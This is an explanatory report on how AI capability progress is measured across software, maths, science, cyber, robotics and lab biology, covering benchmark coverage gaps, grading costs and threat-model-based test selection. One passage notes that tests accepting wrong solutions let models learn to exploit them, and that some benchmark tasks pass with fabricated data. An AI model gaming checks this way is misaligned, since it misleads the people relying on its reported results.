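Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports later results for this range, "The Last Ones": Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. Mythos Preview also completed 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before. AISI cautions that these results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems.

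In mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro's AIME score is close to the maximum, equivalent to about 14.3 of 15 points. Near the top, a single question has a large effect on the estimated time horizon. With a slope of 0.6 and questions of equal length, going from 13 correct answers to 14 multiplies the estimate by about 2.4, and a perfect score makes it infinite. In 2025, METR suggested extending the series to FrontierMath, which then had a much higher ceiling than other question sets.

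Science questions reached a similar limit. METR found that the strongest models did nearly as well on GPQA Diamond questions that take experts a long time as on short ones, so their time horizons were no longer reliable. AISI uses its own questions, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, which leaves room to measure models well beyond expert level. AISI has found that the leading models far surpass these experts in biology and are catching up quickly in chemistry.

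METR has published no comparable recent figure for computer use. Its tracking page mainly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and refers readers to the 2025 study for other domains. If the horizon for computer use was 2 minutes in March 2025, it would have reached about 20 minutes by November 2026 if it doubled every six months, or 34 hours if it doubled every two months. Both rates are within the range METR found for other domains, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to computer use now.

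### Were the fastest domains already instrumented?

The table lists these speeds with the date of an early public indicator for each domain. The dates are the years benchmarks were published, except for self-driving and cyber. The self-driving date is 2017, when Waymo began publishing claims about the distance between interventions, and the cyber date is approximate. Older tests may exist, so monitoring could have started by these dates and possibly earlier.

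| Domain | Doubling time in METR's 2025 study | Latest evidence of speed | Public indicator by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | About 4 months | 89 days since 2024; recent models beyond the reliable range | 2023 (SWE-bench) |
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | AIME nearly saturated | 2021 (MATH) |
| Science questions | 2 to 6 months | GPQA saturated; models above experts in biology | 2023 (GPQA) |
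| Computer use | Similar to software | None from METR since the 2025 study | 2023 (WebArena) |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | About 20 months | None from METR since the 2025 study | 2017 (Waymo's claims) |
| Cyber | Not included | 4.7 months in February 2026; later models faster | About 2024 (AISI) |

On this evidence, all the fast domains had indicators before their recent surges. Competition mathematics had an indicator about three years before its rapid growth in 2024. Software had a shorter gap, with SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, in place before the 89-day trend began. AISI was testing cyber skills while models were still at beginner level. Nobody can say which domain advanced fastest in 2026, because no common scale covers all of them and METR's suite reached its limit partway through the year.

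Forecasters also named some of these domains in advance, but were less accurate about speed. According to Naam, the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, predicted that models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. It identified the right domain, but Naam calculates that it overstated the length of real research tasks models can complete by a factor of more than 100. AISI's November 2025 estimate for cyber was too low. Neither case tests whether forecasters would have noticed a surge in a domain they hadn't already listed, and a few examples can't establish how often they choose the right domains.

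An older example suggests that small differences between tasks can greatly affect when computers master them. According to METR, computers became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Someone tracking chess as a stand-in for competitive games would have expected superhuman Go almost two decades too early. A stand-in can also mislead in the other direction, if computers master an untracked game first.

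### The limits of looking only at measured domains

The table is almost bound to look reassuring, because it includes only domains that somebody measured. If an unmeasured ability had grown faster than mathematics in 2024, there would be no data series to compare. Video understanding is close to an example. By the time METR examined it, models could already answer more than half the questions about hour-long videos, and METR's scale could not show how quickly they had reached that level.

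Benchmark designers' choices also affect which rates of progress are measured. METR considers it plausible that people build benchmarks for domains where progress is about to happen, which would bias the data towards fast domains. One of the researchers behind the original study later said that METR itself mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and METR lists this among the measure's limitations. Low scores on a new benchmark therefore don't show that measurement began before the growth did, because designers would have left out tasks that models had already learned.

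Competition mathematics doubled four times a year, so the fastest domain of that period grew at least that fast. An unmeasured domain could have grown faster.

Measured domains tend to be the fast ones, so the average unmeasured domain is probably slower, but the fastest one matters most for monitoring. Suppose that measured domains double three times a year on average, while twenty unmeasured ones average 1.5 doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.25 and independent speeds. The fastest of the twenty would still be expected to double about 3.8 times a year (1.5 + 1.87 × 1.25), and there would be a 37% chance that at least one doubled more than four times. These inputs are invented, and better data would change the result, but unmeasured domains can be half as fast on average and still include one that advances faster than the measured average.

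METR reports that it had only one benchmark for visual computer use, which it chose itself, and few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate. It also notes that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. These series do not show how fast AI is improving at calming a frightened patient, settling a dispute between colleagues, or persuading people, which has more obvious potential for misuse.

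## Which domains existing benchmarks cover, and why

Management, nursing and persuasion are missing from the speed data largely because few benchmarks cover them. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such gaps extend by comparing 43 AI agent benchmarks (72,342 tasks in total) with the whole US labour market.

### An audit of 43 benchmarks

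Wang and colleagues included a benchmark if the system has to act step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and if at least some of its tasks resemble real work. They used two lists from O*NET. One has 23 job families, such as legal work or sales, and the other has 41 work activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information. They call the first list domains and the second skills. The audit then went as follows:

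1. For most of the large benchmarks, the researchers drew tasks in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. This left 10,288 tasks.
2. They gave GPT-5 each task's instructions together with the two lists, and asked it to name every job family and activity the task involved.
3. They calculated what share of each list the tasks reached.
4. They compared the number of tasks in each job family with the number of people who work in it and what those people earn.

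They also had a Claude model label the tasks in each occupation as digital or physical, to estimate how much of the work people do on computers.

GPT-5 found a job family for 91.2% of the tasks and an activity for 95.5%. Two people checked its choices on 90 randomly chosen tasks, with agreement of 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. The paper's appendix instead describes three reviewers, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. Both versions suggest that GPT-5 got up to about one task in ten wrong.

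Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domain list (13 of 23 job families) and 85.4% of the skill list (35 of 41 activities). These figures are generous, because a single task is enough for a job family to count as covered. Most of the benchmarking effort goes to computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management is 88% digital but has only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%, and legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%. One mapping in ten may be wrong, so shares this small could be off by a large factor, but the contrast with computing is too large for mapping errors to explain.

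Benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much it relies on them. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Having more tasks does not make a benchmark broader. GAIA, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, covered 11 job families, while WebShop, with 12,251 online shopping tasks, covered two. The researchers sampled 300 tasks from each.

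The audit's main limit as a guide to what to monitor is that employment does not measure risk. The number of lawyers in the United States is a poor guide to how much harm an AI system with legal skills could do. A monitor who allocated tests by employment would give computing less attention, although coding ability matters for both cyberattacks and AI research. The audit also leaves out single-step tests such as question sets, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, already cover parts of many neglected domains. Finally, it counts published tasks without considering whether anyone still runs them on new systems, although a domain with 200 tasks run every quarter is better monitored than one with 10,000 tasks unused since publication.

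### Streetlight bias

Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than employment or economic value does. Benchmark designers favour domains where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This is streetlight bias, or measuring what is easy to measure instead of what matters. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) found similar habits in their review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks. Their report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, describes too much focus on text and on one-time tests.

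The bias matters for monitoring because a quick automatic check makes a task useful for training as well as testing. Suppose someone writes a test that fails while a program has a certain bug and passes once the bug is fixed. Writing the test takes some work, but it can then grade any number of attempts in seconds, with no dispute about the result, so the bug makes a good benchmark task. A developer can use the same kind of test in reinforcement learning, where the model tries to fix many bugs many times and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Scores on coding benchmarks then rise, including on bugs the model has never seen.

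*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the main domains where quick checks exist. Quick checks are needed because there are so many attempts to grade. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which built training tasks in machine-learning research, had GPT-5 make up to 256 attempts at each of 555 tasks just to measure their difficulty. That makes up to 142,000 attempts. If each took an expert an hour to grade, the grading would take one person about 70 years of full-time work.

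AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* draws on expert interviews about what still stands in the way of AI that could automate most cognitive work. It lists hard-to-verify tasks first among eight limitations. AI systems already match human experts in some easily checked domains but lag elsewhere. According to the report, strategic decisions are hard to check because their results may take years to appear, and by then it is difficult to say which action caused them. Other decisions depend on taste or intuition, which people cannot rate objectively. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough to automate most cognitive work, so the interviews do not represent the whole field. AISI suggests watching for wins in competitions that a computer cannot mark, such as essay prizes.

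Economic incentives may make the gaps in coverage last. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a benchmark question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems. As systems improve, new questions have to be harder and fewer people can write them, so the cost of each useful question rises faster and faster. A private company that builds a benchmark also receives only part of the benefit, since everyone else can use the scores, so it invests too little. The rising cost is an assumption of the model, and the paper's labour-market data come from the company micro1. But the argument gives a plausible reason why benchmarks in fields like law or management will not appear automatically once systems become good enough to need them.

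Checks that are easy to run can also be wrong and make progress in well-measured domains look faster than it is. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject correct solutions. Tests that accept incorrect solutions are worse for training, because the model learns to exploit them. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, another programming benchmark. In 13 of them, a solution could contain wrong data, such as made-up records, and still pass every test. One task was to upload a list of users. The tests checked that the script ran and wrote a file to the right place, but not that the file contained the right users.

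### Whether the fastest domains are the measured ones

If the same property makes a domain easy to measure and easy to train, the domains improving fastest should mostly be ones that somebody already measures. That would help people who monitor AI progress, but we cannot test this prediction with the speed data, which include only measured domains.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* because they did not rely on existing benchmarks. They took 6,648 work tasks from O*NET, wrote one or two realistic examples of most of them, and had five of 41 language models answer each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without changes. They gave just over 60,000 ratings across 12,078 examples, or about one rating per answer.

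Newer models improved by similar amounts in almost all job families. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across all models, the success rate was 55.6% on computing and mathematics tasks and 60% overall, although computing and mathematics tasks also took people much longer than most. So models also improved at work that few benchmarks cover, and there is no sign that they improved faster there than at coding.

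Because the prompts contained all the necessary information and answers were text of at most 700 words, the study provides little evidence about agents that work for hours with files and software, where training on checkable tasks may make the most difference. The researchers also included only tasks that GPT-4 estimated a language model could speed up by at least 10%. Job families are broad, so grouping results by them could hide a surge in one ability.

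Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every 2.7 months, which would make ordinary text-based work one of the fastest domains on METR's scale. But success rates in their data hardly fall as tasks get longer, so even a small improvement greatly lengthens the time horizon. They estimate that success rates fall four times as steeply in METR's data, and with that slope the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates, which on this evidence is the safer choice for comparing domains.

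The weak point in the reassuring argument is that developers also train on tasks that no public benchmark mirrors. A task without a check cannot be used for this kind of training until someone writes one, as *Veritas* explains, but researchers are making that step cheaper:

- The developers of *UI-Mate* (2026), an agent that operates computer programs, generate training tasks automatically because writing them by hand is expensive. Each task's check must give 0 for the starting state of the computer and 1 for a correctly finished one. A further stage tests whether the check really matches the instructions.
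- The *ML-AutoResearch* team verifies its research tasks without any human input, so the number of tasks depends on computing power and not on the budget for human labour.
- *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends reinforcement learning to domains without automatic checks by using rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer.

Developers also have an older method for subjective tasks, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this method remains necessary where correctness depends on taste or context, but the feedback is noisy and varies from person to person.

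These published methods do not show how much the leading companies use them, or in which domains. It is also unclear how far the gains carry over to tasks that are hard to check, although Epoch AI considers it possible that systems now improve at everything at once. So there is no clear example yet of a domain where AI is improving quickly, developers trained their systems in private, and nobody outside measured the progress.

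However, results in a domain can be easy for a developer to check but hard for anyone else, and persuasion may be an example. A company whose chatbot recommends products can record whether each user buys something, which gives it an automatic reward signal for every conversation. An outside monitor doesn't have those records and would have to recruit people for an experiment. We can expect fast-improving domains to have benchmarks only when outsiders can check the results too, so monitors should find out who can easily do so in each domain. Domains where only developers can do so deserve the most attention, because AI could improve quickly in them without any change in public scores.

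### Scoring what a program cannot check

Human graders can cover domains without automatic checks, but they cost more and disagree with one another. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them. Other professionals in the same occupation grade those 220 by ranking a person's work and an AI system's work without knowing which is which. The score is the share of tasks on which the AI system wins or ties. The score does not saturate easily, because the designers can replace the human work with that of a stronger AI system.

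The blinding was imperfect, since graders could sometimes recognise a model by its style. The tasks also come with full instructions and allow only one attempt, unlike much real work. An automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI models that judged GDPval tasks agreed with one another 72 to 77% of the time. That consistency doesn't show that their judgments were right, because the models may share the same mistakes.

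*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compares AI work with finished projects bought from freelancers, including architecture, product design and video work. The 240 projects took people an average of 28.9 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The team had tried detailed rubrics for each project but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. This finding is also a reason to doubt that training on rubrics always produces real ability.

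At the launch in October 2025, the six AI systems tested completed between 0.8% and 2.5% of the projects, or two to six projects each, which is too few to rank them. Small improvements don't show up when results are this close to zero, so the researchers also ran a preference test in which evaluators saw the work of two systems and chose the better one. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The ratings ranged from 411 to 509, so evaluators should prefer the highest-rated system over the lowest-rated one about 64% of the time.

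| Method | Time per judgement | Graders' time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: AI against expert | Over an hour | About 2,000 hours per system | 71% |
| Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it? | 11.4 minutes | About 135 hours per system | 94.4% |
| Remote Labor Index: which of two AI systems is better? | 17.4 minutes | About 210 hours per pair | 56.9% |

The hours are estimated from the number of tasks and graders, assuming for GDPval that experts grade each system separately. The agreement rates are not directly comparable, because evaluators agree almost automatically when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time, so the 94.4% is weak evidence that evaluators would agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. The 56.9% for the preference test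 is better than it looks, since evaluators could also choose a tie and would agree a third of the time by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

Preference tests can also use the general public, as the website Chatbot Arena does. This is cheaper than hiring experts, but most people find it easier to judge whether legal advice is clear than whether it is correct. A preference also shows only which of two systems is better, and both may be useless.

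METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic and human scoring of the same work. Researchers gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, chose one attempt per task at random, and judged whether the project could use the code without substantial extra work. They looked for missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other quality problems. Much of the code that worked was not usable as it stood. The person who shared METR's post on the forum LessWrong cautioned that the study was too small for its exact numbers to mean much.

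A larger follow-up in March 2026 reached a similar conclusion. According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, maintainers of projects such as scikit-learn reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Depending on the model, they would have rejected half to two-thirds of the changes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. But they also approved only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which had passed the tests and already been accepted. They approved the AI changes about half to three-quarters as often as the human ones. METR (2026) adds that better prompting might fix many of the problems, and that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

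If automatic scores overstate systems' ability by a constant amount, they still show roughly how fast the systems improve. If the overstatement grows as developers train on the tests, the scores will overstate the speed of progress as well. Monitors can check for this by having people review a small sample of passing work from each new generation of models.

A preference test may be the cheapest way to start monitoring a domain that has no benchmark. A monitor could have three people each compare a new system with the one it replaces on 50 real tasks. At 17.4 minutes per comparison, this would take about 44 hours in total. A preference for the new system on 64% of the tasks would be only just distinguishable from an even split, so the test would miss modest gains. It would probably still reveal a large jump, and the monitor could then pay for a bigger test.

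## Robots and other physical tasks

Graders can compare two AI systems' office work from anywhere. To compare two robots on physical tasks, a monitor also needs the robots, the objects, a room, and someone to put everything back after each attempt. This makes physical ability one of the most expensive domains to monitor.

### How researchers test a robot

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which start from a model trained on images and text and then learn from recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested five of these models and three general-purpose AI models between 17 September and 28 October 2026, using four kinds of robot. One part of the project follows a common procedure:

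1. Researchers write a card for each task with the instruction, the objects, the starting layout, a time limit and the conditions for success.
2. An operator steers the robot through the task 100 times, and each policy trains on the recordings.
3. Each policy attempts the task 25 times. Operators reset the scene by hand after each attempt.
4. Operators score whether the attempt succeeded and how many intermediate steps the policy completed, such as grasping a cube. If an attempt might damage something, they can stop it and count it as a failure.

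The project hired up to 30 full-time operators. Other teams run fewer trials. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 real-world tasks on three robots, allows 10 trials per task. It also has expert operators do the same tasks by remote control, which helps show whether the policy or the robot's hardware caused a failure.

Few trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 35% to 93%. For 18 successes in 25 attempts, it still runs from about 51% to 88%. A standard formula gives the number of trials needed to tell apart two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂:

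trials per policy = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁−p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the formula gives 384 trials per policy, and a slightly more exact version gives about 390. At six minutes an attempt, running 390 trials of each policy would take 78 hours of robot time, not counting resets.

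Large jumps take far fewer trials to detect. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time takes only about 23 trials of each, so a small test can still reveal a surge.

### Why results do not transfer between laboratories

A success rate also depends on where researchers measured it. Lighting, camera position and object placement can differ between laboratories testing the same task, so a gap between their scores may have nothing to do with the policies. Nguyen and colleagues recorded their demonstrations on the same robots and in the same places as the tests, so their scores may not hold elsewhere.

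In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and ran two anonymous policies one after the other on the same scene, which avoided comparing raw scores from different places. In more than 600 such comparisons, this method ranked seven policies more accurately than conventional centralised tests. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is also a large-scale test on real robots.

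Nguyen and colleagues extended the paired method to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They split the sites at random into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. For two of the robot types, the two halves ranked about 85% of the pairs of systems in the same order. For a third, a low-cost single arm, the figure was 59%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

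In the test with demonstrations, the rankings also differed from robot to robot (agreement was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1). Each robot had its own tasks, so the differences may come from the tasks rather than the robots' bodies. Either way, a monitor should not treat a result from one robot and a few tasks as a measure of manipulation in general.

Rankings also require many comparisons. A ranking built from randomly chosen comparisons needed about 1,100 of them to agree with the final ranking on 90% of pairs of policies, and about 4,800 to agree on 95%. Concentrating on the pairs whose order was most uncertain cut the number needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500. To see progress in such a ranking, a monitor would have to keep at least one old policy in the comparisons as a fixed reference.

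### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots still failed most of the time at tasks they had not been specifically trained for. No system that Nguyen and colleagues tested succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any of six categories, such as stacking objects or handling cloth. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

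Training on 100 demonstrations helped greatly. The best policy then averaged 82% on the low-cost arm, 84% on a research-grade arm and 94% on a two-armed robot. On a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks, although the policies met 13% to 23% of the intermediate criteria on average. Zero successes in 25 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%. Results varied widely between tasks. One policy opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in its holder, while another placed the marker 88% of the time but never opened the drawer.

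General-purpose AI models did about as well as specialised robot policies. In 901 paired attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made 12 and 11 percentage points more progress on average than the robot policies, while xAI's Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. According to *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ranks above 40 public policies on a 42-task RoboDojo evaluation, though it has trouble with precision and fast movement. Physical ability can improve when a developer releases a better general model, so a monitor who follows only robotics companies could miss the improvement.

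The clearest evidence on speed comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition in which policies control a simulated robot doing household chores. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the 2025 edition had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. Completing a task scores 1, and partial success scores the share of the task's goals achieved.

| Test | Date | Design | Best reported result |
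|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR Challenge | 2025 | Simulation, 50 tasks | Score of 0.260 (winner) |
| BEHAVIOR Challenge | 2026 | Simulation, 100 tasks | Score of 0.615, with 41% full success (second place) |
| Nguyen and colleagues, no training for the task | Sept–Oct 2026 | Real robots, 124 sites | 13% success in the best category |
| Nguyen and colleagues, after 100 demonstrations | Sept–Oct 2026 | Real robots, 20 tasks, 25 trials each | 82% to 94% on three robots, 0% on the humanoid |

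The BEHAVIOR scores come from He, Ye and colleagues, whose entry took second place in 2026 (*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a slightly higher score of 0.641 on the public test set, but the developers measured it themselves.

The best scores more than doubled between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, but the organisers also added 50 tasks and cut the time limit from twice the average human time to one and a half times. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues won in 2025 and entered again in 2026, which allows a closer comparison. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports that their learned policy's score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite the shorter time limit. They came ninth in 2026, so the leading teams probably improved more.

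The OECD's ratings of 2 out of 5 for manipulation and robotic intelligence (the ability to combine perception, movement and planning to act independently) date from November 2024. A level 2 robot can put toy blocks from a table into a container, or carry materials around a factory. For manipulation, setting a table is level 3, unloading a dishwasher is level 4 and helping a person to dress is level 5. In 2026, some robot-control policies can stack cups and close a microwave door after training on demonstrations, but higher levels also require robots to cope with clutter and unfamiliar conditions. The low success rates without such training suggest that level 2 is still roughly right.

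### No time horizon for manipulation

Nobody appears to have published a series for robot manipulation comparable to METR's time horizons. Fithian sees physical intelligence as a promising domain for the method but warns that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty. The drawer and marker tasks illustrate the problem, since both are short but two policies had opposite results on them.

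The BEHAVIOR Challenge comes closest to supporting a time-horizon estimate for robots, because its organisers record how long people take. In 2026 the average was 352 seconds. Applying METR's formula to the second-placed entry's 41.2% success rate, with the usual slope of 0.6, gives a 50% horizon of about four minutes. This figure is rough because the slope comes from software tasks and the human times come from people steering the simulated robot, which is probably slower than using their own hands. One estimate also can't give a doubling time, which would require full-success rates on the same tasks for several years.

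### Hands-on laboratory work

Laboratory biology is another physical domain, but there a person usually does the physical work with advice from the AI system. Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help novices produce dangerous viruses, and much of the evidence comes from written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that measured how much AI helps novices in the laboratory.

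The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Staff scored the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

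Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably, four times as many as took part.

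There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers decided to pool the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anything from slight harm to substantial help.

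Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting. Anyone who inferred practical ability from those scores would have expected a large effect, as forecasters did. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the test questions in technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models also often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video demonstrates handling skills better than text.

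A high written score is therefore weak evidence of practical ability, though a low score is probably better evidence against it, since someone who relies on a model for instructions needs them to be right. The trial provides little evidence about current risk because it tested models that are now more than a year old, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

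### Does slow progress excuse thin monitoring?

Some evidence suggests that physical ability needs little monitoring because it advances slowly. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled only about every 20 months, the OECD's ratings of physical ability are low, and robots rarely succeed at unfamiliar tasks. Companies also have to build and deliver robots, so a sudden improvement would spread more slowly than a software update. That delay doesn't apply to laboratory advice, which reaches anyone with an internet connection.

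Progress may also look slow because hardly anyone measures it. The OECD found few benchmarks of manipulation, even fewer that compare systems over time, and none that fully cover levels 4 and 5. In the one competition that repeats largely similar tasks every year, the best scores more than doubled.

There is good evidence that AI's ability at physical tasks is low, but only weak evidence that progress is slow. Nguyen and colleagues covered many places and tasks, but at only one point in time, and the driving figure covers only Tesla. Low scores do not justify infrequent monitoring while the rate of progress is unknown. Cost is a better reason to keep the programme small, and a small programme can still be useful. A monitor could repeat the same few tasks on the same robots every six months and include an old policy for reference. It should also score intermediate steps, because these can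 show improvement while full success is still near zero.

### Substitute signals

Monitors who can't afford physical tests can use cheaper signals, but each has a serious weakness.

| Signal | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driving records | Years of data from real roads | Driving involves no handling of objects, and comparable data from Waymo are missing |
| Robot deployments | Evidence that robots work well enough for someone to pay for them | Many factory robots repeat fixed movements in controlled spaces, and sales also depend on prices and wages |
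| Simulation scores | Cheap, repeatable tests with automatic scoring | Simulated cameras, objects and time differ from real ones |
| Written tests | Quick results for every new model | They leave out handling skills and the user's own mistakes |

Simulation is the best of these for manipulation because it tests the ability itself, and it can be very cheap. Larchenko and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts at household tasks in about 20 hours for roughly $300. At that price, the 780 attempts needed to compare a policy that succeeds 60% of the time with one that succeeds 50% of the time would cost about $230. AI agents that reason at length cost far more to test. *RoboHarness* (2026) tested one on only five versions of each task because of a limited budget.

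The scores of such agents are also harder to interpret. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the simulated robot on 14 tasks, where it scored 0.639 on average, compared with 0.108 for their learned policy. They chose tasks on which their policy was weak, so the gap overstates the agent's general advantage. The simulation also paused whenever the agent was thinking, while in a real kitchen a pan would keep heating. An attempt took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the simulated time.

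*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports a mean score of 46.5% on six BEHAVIOR tasks where earlier entries had struggled, but its agents first explored each task in 128 simulated episodes. On a real robot, someone would have to reset the scene for each episode. During practice, the agents could also save the scene and return to it after a mistake. The simulated depth readings were accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre, far better than ordinary depth cameras.

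Monitors can measure how much these differences matter by testing the same policies in simulation and on real robots. According to He and colleagues, RoboDojo pairs both kinds of test. A monitor could run the simulation for each major new system and the real-robot test once a year. If scores rose in simulation but not on real robots, the simulation would no longer be a reliable substitute.

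## Choosing domains by threat model or by broad coverage

Some tests cost far more than others, so a monitor also has to decide which domains to spend money on. It can choose by threat model and spend where a known harm could arise, or it can aim for broad coverage and spread the money over all areas of ability, whether or not anyone has linked them to a harm. Stratified selection is one form of broad coverage.

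### From a harm to a test

A monitor with a threat model looks for the steps at which most attackers fail, because AI can help most there, and tests the abilities those steps require. It doesn't need to test the abilities behind steps that are easy without AI.

Suppose an attack has four steps, and an unskilled attacker succeeds at them 90%, 90%, 10% and 80% of the time (invented figures). All four have to work, so the attack succeeds about 6% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8). An AI system that raises the success rate of the third step to 50% raises that of the whole attack to 32%. One that makes the first step certain raises it only to 7%. A test of the third ability is therefore worth much more than a test of the first.

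The weakest step can change. If AI raises the third step's success rate to 90%, the attack succeeds 58% of the time and the fourth step becomes the weakest. A monitor who keeps testing only the third step would miss the added risk if AI then improved the fourth, so threat models need regular revision.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this procedure. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to follow them. The method covers only foreseeable harms, because nobody can trace the steps to a harm that nobody has thought of.

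### What the frameworks cover

The most explicit selection rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
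- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

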